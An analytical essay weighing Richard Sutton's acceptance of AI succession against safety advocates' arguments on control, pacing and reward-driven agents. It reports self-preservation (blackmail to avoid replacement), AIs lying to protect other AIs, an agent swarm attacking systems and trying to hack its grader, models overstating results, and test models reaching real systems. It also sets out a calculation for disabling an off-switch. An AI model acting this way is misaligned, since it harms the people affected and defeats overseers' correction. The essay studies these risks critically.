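Patel pointed out that Nazis were human too, and said that kinship would not make people comfortable about handing power to the next generation if they knew it would be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. He also said that people's attitudes to change depend on what they think of the present. He thinks the present is "pretty bad" and humanity's record is not very good, so he is open to change.

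Most people have never controlled the world, and anyone who defends "human control" should remember this. But people without power can still lose a great deal, as when a farmer with no say over a war is killed in it. A bad situation gives people a reason to want improvement, but not to accept just any change. Patel made this point with the Bolshevik Revolution. A Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

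Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to have things always go humanity's way because humans were here first. He asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future. He recommended that people work on their own lives and families, which they can control much better, because if everybody insists on their own plan for the whole world, they will end up fighting.

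This answer is persuasive against people who want to determine the values of the distant future, but less so against people who only want to survive and keep what they have. Wanting not to be harmed is the sort of local goal that Sutton recommends, rather than a plan for the universe.

Patel then drew a different lesson from the comparison with children, saying that good parents don't decide that their son will be president, but do try to give him sound values in case he becomes powerful. Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel didn't think so, but said that people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, and that this might be a reasonable target for AI. Sutton didn't reject the idea, and added that any change should be voluntary instead of imposed on people, which he called "a very important point".

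Patel made the stronger argument in this exchange. Parents who disagree about religion and politics can still teach a child not to steal, so a lack of universal agreement on values is no reason to teach none. Whether engineers can reliably instil such values in an AI is a separate technical dispute. Sutton's own addition that succession has to be voluntary causes him more trouble, because people must then be able to refuse it or ask for more time, and Clark noted in 2023 that many were already calling for a slowdown. Nobody can individually opt out of a world in which AI holds most of the power, so it would not be enough for Sutton to reply that each person should decide whether to live and work with AI.

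### The Toronto discussion

Sutton discussed related questions with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, at the University of Toronto on June 21, 2023, two weeks before his Shanghai talk. Gillian Hadfield, who directed the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, moderated. Sutton said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and warned that AIs that people held in an inferior position might eventually assert their place as successors.

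If advanced AI systems have interests, Sutton's moral point is serious, but it applies to how people treat systems that already exist. A laboratory does not enslave anyone by putting off building a new one. Someone who shares his worry could even favour a pause, to find out which systems can be wronged before companies make millions of copies of them.

Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of what Sutton said and shared his view of technology as something like an ecology. But he thought that view was hard to reconcile with treating intelligence as a matter of dominance and hierarchy. He said there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said his aim was to find approaches that avoid dominance.

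The historical claim is doubtful. Humans have wiped out many animal species by hunting them and destroying their habitats, mostly without wanting to exterminate them. In the Patel interview, Sutton himself brought up the Neanderthals, who disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory, although scientists still dispute why.

According to Rifat, the panel also discussed corporations and governments as structures larger than any human, but he attributes no objection to Hadfield. The comparison offers some comfort, because people already live with organizations far more capable than themselves and partly restrain them by law. But corporations and governments need human workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some power over them, while a society of highly capable AIs might not need people for anything.

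### Can power flow to AI without anyone dominating?

Sutton expects power to go to the most intelligent, yet he wants a world that nobody dominates. These positions seem contradictory, because if AI became far more intelligent than people, the first implies that it would dominate.

The best way to reconcile them is to read "the most intelligent" as a large and varied group. Humans hold most of the power on Earth, yet no single human rules the rest, and the same could be true of AIs. Sutton's remarks to Sequoia Capital in 2026 support this reading. He expected AI to have a single design but "many minds", which would learn different things because they had different experiences. His co-founder Khurram Javed added that the two largest systems in the world could never fully model each other, because they would be equally complex. When a host asked whether humans would become irrelevant, Sutton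 said, "I don't think that's true at all", and predicted a more exciting world for them.

For this to work, no AI or group of AIs acting together can get far ahead of the others. Javed's point doesn't guarantee that, because generals win wars without a complete model of the enemy, and one system might become much larger than its rivals. Digital minds are also easy to copy. Sutton told Patel that an AI might send copies of itself around the world to learn and report back to a central master, which he thought would be very powerful. In such a world, many minds might all act on a single will.

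Sutton does see an obstacle to such an empire. The central mind would have to absorb what its copies had learned, and the new material could contain viruses or hidden goals that change or destroy it. If that danger is serious, large AIs may prefer to deal with one another as separate parties. Safety advocates similarly fear that humans will come to rely on AI systems whose goals they cannot check. Sutton thinks a superintelligence should be careful about hidden goals, so it seems reasonable for humans to be careful too.

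Humans would also need something to bargain with, because AIs that keep one another in check may not protect anyone else. Sutton's best answer is augmentation, since he always includes enhanced humans among the possible successors. People who could improve their own minds might remain worth trading with, but the improvements would have to keep pace with AI and reach most people, not just the rich. Cheap AI would help too. Oak Lab hopes to run a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, within five to ten years. Many people could afford to run such a system themselves.

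Everyone else would depend on the retirement that Sutton promised in Shanghai. Retired people can collect their pensions because courts enforce their claims against people who are younger and stronger, but courts would have no such power over AIs. While they still can, people would have to build the laws, habits and checks that make AIs likely to respect human property. Sutton's hopes for succession therefore give him a reason to care how much time people have to do this.

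## The safety advocates' case against him, and the evidence on each dispute

Sutton's opponents argue that nobody yet knows how to give a very capable AI goals that people can rely on, and that an AI with almost any other goal would have a reason to take control away from people. They can argue this and still accept that people gain from trade and that AI will probably surpass humans one day.

### Why they expect AI to seek control

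Geoffrey Hinton has made this argument publicly since he left Google in 2023. An agent that can plan sets itself intermediate goals, just as someone who wants to fly abroad first has to get to the airport. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with nearly every final goal, so an AI might try to get more control even if nobody asked it to and it had no desire to dominate anyone.

A small calculation (not Hinton's) shows why the final goal hardly matters. Suppose an AI expects to achieve something worth V by its own measure, whether that is paperclips made or patients cured, but there is a probability p that people will switch it off first. If it disables the switch, its expected result rises from (1 − p)V to V, a gain of pV. With V = 100 and p = 10%, the gain is 10, so the AI does better by disabling the switch whenever the effort and risk of doing so would reduce its expected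 result by less than 10.

The argument fails if obeying people is also one of the AI's goals, or if the AI would lose too much by resisting them. Sutton's plan is to make cooperation benefit the AI, so that it would lose more by resisting. Safety advocates expect AI to lose less by resisting as it becomes more capable, so they mostly want to work on its goals.

In September 2026 Hinton joined calls to slow AI down, as Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. He called the risk of losing control significant and said experts are guessing at the odds. That uncertainty applies to Sutton too, because he needs some estimate of the odds to call the concerns overblown. The same month, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, said he shared fears about AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement, according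 to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Yoshua Bengio relies more on experiments. In *AI's Power, Pitfalls and Potential*, a 2026 podcast from the Canadian bank RBC, he said AI systems have "uncontrolled implicit goals". He thinks they have absorbed human drives, such as the desire not to die, because developers train them mainly to imitate people. In laboratory tests, systems have been willing to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, and have lied and cheated to preserve other AIs. Bengio acknowledged that most of the evidence comes from laboratories, but said strange behaviour was becoming more common outside them.

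Bengio's main remedy is technical. LawZero, a non-profit he leads, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to answer honestly without pursuing goals of its own. It would first serve as a guardrail, predicting whether another AI's actions would cause harm and blocking them if so. Bengio told RBC that he had become much more optimistic about building AI that will not harm people, so Sutton's 2023 remark that Bengio had gone to the side of fear describes him less well now.

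Sutton and Bengio also both dislike domination, but Sutton mostly fears that a regulator will end up dominating everyone, while Bengio fears that the company that wins the AI race will. Bengio described the competition between AI companies as a race for monopoly, and he would like several governments to agree to create AIs as public goods.

### How much to slow down

Safety advocates disagree about whether to stop AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace but no halt. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was an incident that alarmed him, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves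 for the group and tried to hack the grader evaluating them.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted AI companies to start by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, he wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

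Amodei agrees with Sutton that the 2023 proposal for a pause was a mistake. Amodei thinks the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and compares studying them to doing human psychology experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument for delay than the one in the pause letter, because Amodei explains what researchers would do with the time.

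In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thought companies could build it safely. He proposed laws that would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help develop later ones.

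Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China still seemed determined to race, he argued, the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the US alone will not be enough.

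His group's model suggests that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, but they are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, so his other measures would have to provide most of the delay.

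Sutton does not appear to have replied publicly to either man. He would presumably object to the power to block training, which is centralized control as he uses the term. He has less reason to object to the outside evaluators that Anthropic has voluntarily let in. He might also ask who benefits, since Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But objections to a pause do not refute the case for going more slowly, and both proposals depend on whether advanced AI is likely to turn against people.

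### Would a reward-driven agent turn against people?

Sutton co-wrote a proposal for steering the kind of AI he expects. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver predicted that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience instead of from human data. They suggested rewarding these agents based on measurements of the world, such as exam results, profits or energy consumption. No single measurement would suit every user, so a neural network would choose and combine measurements to fit each request. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

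In simplified form, the reward is r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a measurement and each w is its weight. The agent learns to maximize its reward over time. Users report how satisfied they are, and a second learning process adjusts the weights to increase their satisfaction. If the fitness agent pushes someone to walk until they are exhausted, they complain and the weight on steps falls. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can steer a large amount of independent learning this way.

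Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that such agents are coming. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) he argues that this scheme would not control them:

1. A reward only approximates what people want. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.
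2. Programmers can usually correct this today by watching what the agent does and changing the reward.
3. An agent that plans well enough will expect such corrections. If they would stop it from getting what it currently wants, it has a reason to hide its intentions or copy itself somewhere else.
4. Adjusting the weights does not help if every available combination is dangerous. And if the agent's final aim is good feedback, it can get that by pressuring or manipulating the user.

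In the extreme case, the fitness agent would force its user to exercise forever on pain of death.

Byrnes also describes a problem that a perfect reward would not solve. Agents of this type choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A programmer therefore cannot assume that an agent will want whatever its reward favours. Many people, for example, refuse an addictive drug that would feel rewarding because they have learned to see addiction as bad. If the estimate leads an agent to escape, it will be too late to correct the estimate.

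Silver gave a partial answer in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress if it started making too many paperclips, and would change course. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. His answer works if the agent's goal is to reduce the distress itself, but an agent whose goal is only to reduce signals of distress could also do so by stopping people from sending them.

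Sutton and Byrnes also exchanged replies on X. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton complained that people already worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that Sutton is willing to predict future agents' abilities from their algorithms, so he can hardly rule out predicting their motives the same way. Byrnes also compares humanity's position to that of Native Americans when Europeans arrived. The Europeans could have gained from trade, but they often gained more by killing people and taking their land. People do look after pets and elderly parents who produce nothing, because they care about them, and Byrnes wants AI to care about humans in that way.

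Byrnes overstates his case when he says that, without new techniques, a powerful agent of this kind would almost certainly only be pretending to be nice. His argument shows that the proposal offers no assurance of safety, but not how far a trained agent's wishes would stray from its users' or whether the agent would find rebellion worth the risk. He himself thinks a safe reward probably exists, because some capable humans are also kind. But Silver and Sutton are proposing to build these agents, so it's up to them to explain how to stop an agent from tampering with its feedback, and they don't explain this in their sketch.

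Bengio blames imitation of humans for AI's drive to preserve itself, whereas Byrnes credits that imitation with making today's chatbots fairly nice. Both may be right, since human writing contains plenty of both selfishness and kindness. An agent that learned mostly from experience, the kind Sutton favours, would inherit less of either, but it could still work out that being switched off would interfere with its plans. Such an agent may therefore be harder to align than the language models Sutton criticizes.

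Researchers could test this by giving experience-trained agents chances to manipulate their users or block changes to their own reward, then repeating the test with better planners. Byrnes would have less reason to worry if the better planners kept accepting correction even when resisting would increase their reward and they thought nobody was watching. If tampering increased with planning ability despite attempts to train it away, Sutton would have to abandon the scheme or change it substantially.

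### Do many agents keep one another in check?

Sutton could accept that a single agent might be dangerous and still hope that many agents would restrain one another. Whether they would depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose five AI systems watch for theft and each misses 10% of thefts. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a given theft is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they share a blind spot, all five miss the same 10% of thefts, and the four extra systems add nothing.

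There is some evidence that AIs may side with one another. The agents in the Hugging Face incident acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", in Amodei's words, and Bengio reports that systems have lied to preserve other AIs. Sutton instead imagines a society of rivals who each have something to lose if another cheats. But these cases show that having many agents does not guarantee that their interests are independent. Bengio's guardrail also relies on one AI checking another, and it will work only if it does not pick up the faults of the system it monitors.

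A fairer test of Sutton's idea would use agents from several developers, give them conflicting goals, and reward some of them for reporting theft from humans. If theft stayed rare as the agents became more capable than the people they dealt with, that would be good evidence for him. Safety advocates would have the better case if the agents colluded, or if they protected one another's property but not the humans' property.

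### How capable is AI?

In July 2026 Sutton called today's AI weak, unreliable and unable to discover knowledge of its own. His main complaint about large language models, as he told Sequoia Capital, is that "their weights never change". The weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, stay fixed while people use it. Sutton thinks a system that has stopped learning cannot have the expertise of someone with a PhD, and that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

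He supports this with what he and his colleagues call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, so every agent has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. He considers it a big mistake to train models on synthetic data, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* urged researchers to rely on methods that improve with more computing power instead of building in human knowledge. He now thinks language models illustrate both halves of that lesson, since they made excellent use of computing power but will eventually run out of human text.

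His claim about discovery was already wrong when he made it, at least in mathematics. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its suggestions, broke a record in a well-known puzzle about placing points on a grid so that no three lie in a line. It placed 512 points in eight dimensions, up from mathematicians' previous record of 496. In 2025 the same company's AlphaEvolve, which works similarly, found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

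Nobody had found these results before, so the models could not have copied them from human writing. Sutton, who has long recommended search, could reply that the search and the scoring deserve much of the credit, but the systems as a whole did find something new.

A narrower version of his view still has some support. In both cases a computer could check every suggestion, which gave the AI an unusually clear signal of success. That signal is less clear in a business or a laboratory. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. These findings also make it less certain that AI will soon improve itself without human help, although newer models that already knew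 of the method did better.

Sutton is right that AI is unreliable, but this is not very reassuring. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

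A weak system could not have done this. The four Anthropic cases fit the worry that a capable agent will do serious damage because it pursues its task with little regard for anything else. They don't show an AI trying to take control of anything, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them. The attempt to hack the grader in the Hugging Face incident is closer to what Byrnes predicts.

Sutton cited 2040 in both March 2025 and July 2026, but the two answers are hard to compare. In 2025 he gave it as the date by which he saw an even chance that someone would create human-like intelligence. In 2026 he quoted it as the industry's median forecast, and he used a different term for what was being forecast. The two answers therefore don't show whether he became more or less optimistic in between.

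Sutton's own 2025 forecast supports much of the safety advocates' case. It puts the chance of full intelligence by 2030 at one in four, or roughly 5% a year, and implies about 4% a year over the following decade if it hasn't arrived by then. If the 2030 estimate is right, alignment researchers may have very little time, even if language models turn out to be a dead end. Sutton told BetaKit that he doubted language models would lead to full intelligence, and he and two colleagues have written a 12-stage plan for reaching it another way. If the plan worked, it would produce the sort of agent that worries Byrnes most.

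Sutton would have good reason to drop his low opinion of language models if one spent months in an unfamiliar job and became as good at it as a talented human newcomer, or made a major discovery in a science where no computer can check the answer. The advocates who expect rapid self-improvement should become less confident if models keep doing badly on tests like Epoch's even with much more computing power. Amodei's warning about a botnet includes a date, and it will look too pessimistic if the most capable agents are still far from able to build one by September 2027. If they could build one but didn't, researchers would still have to find out whether the agents were well behaved or people had prevented them.
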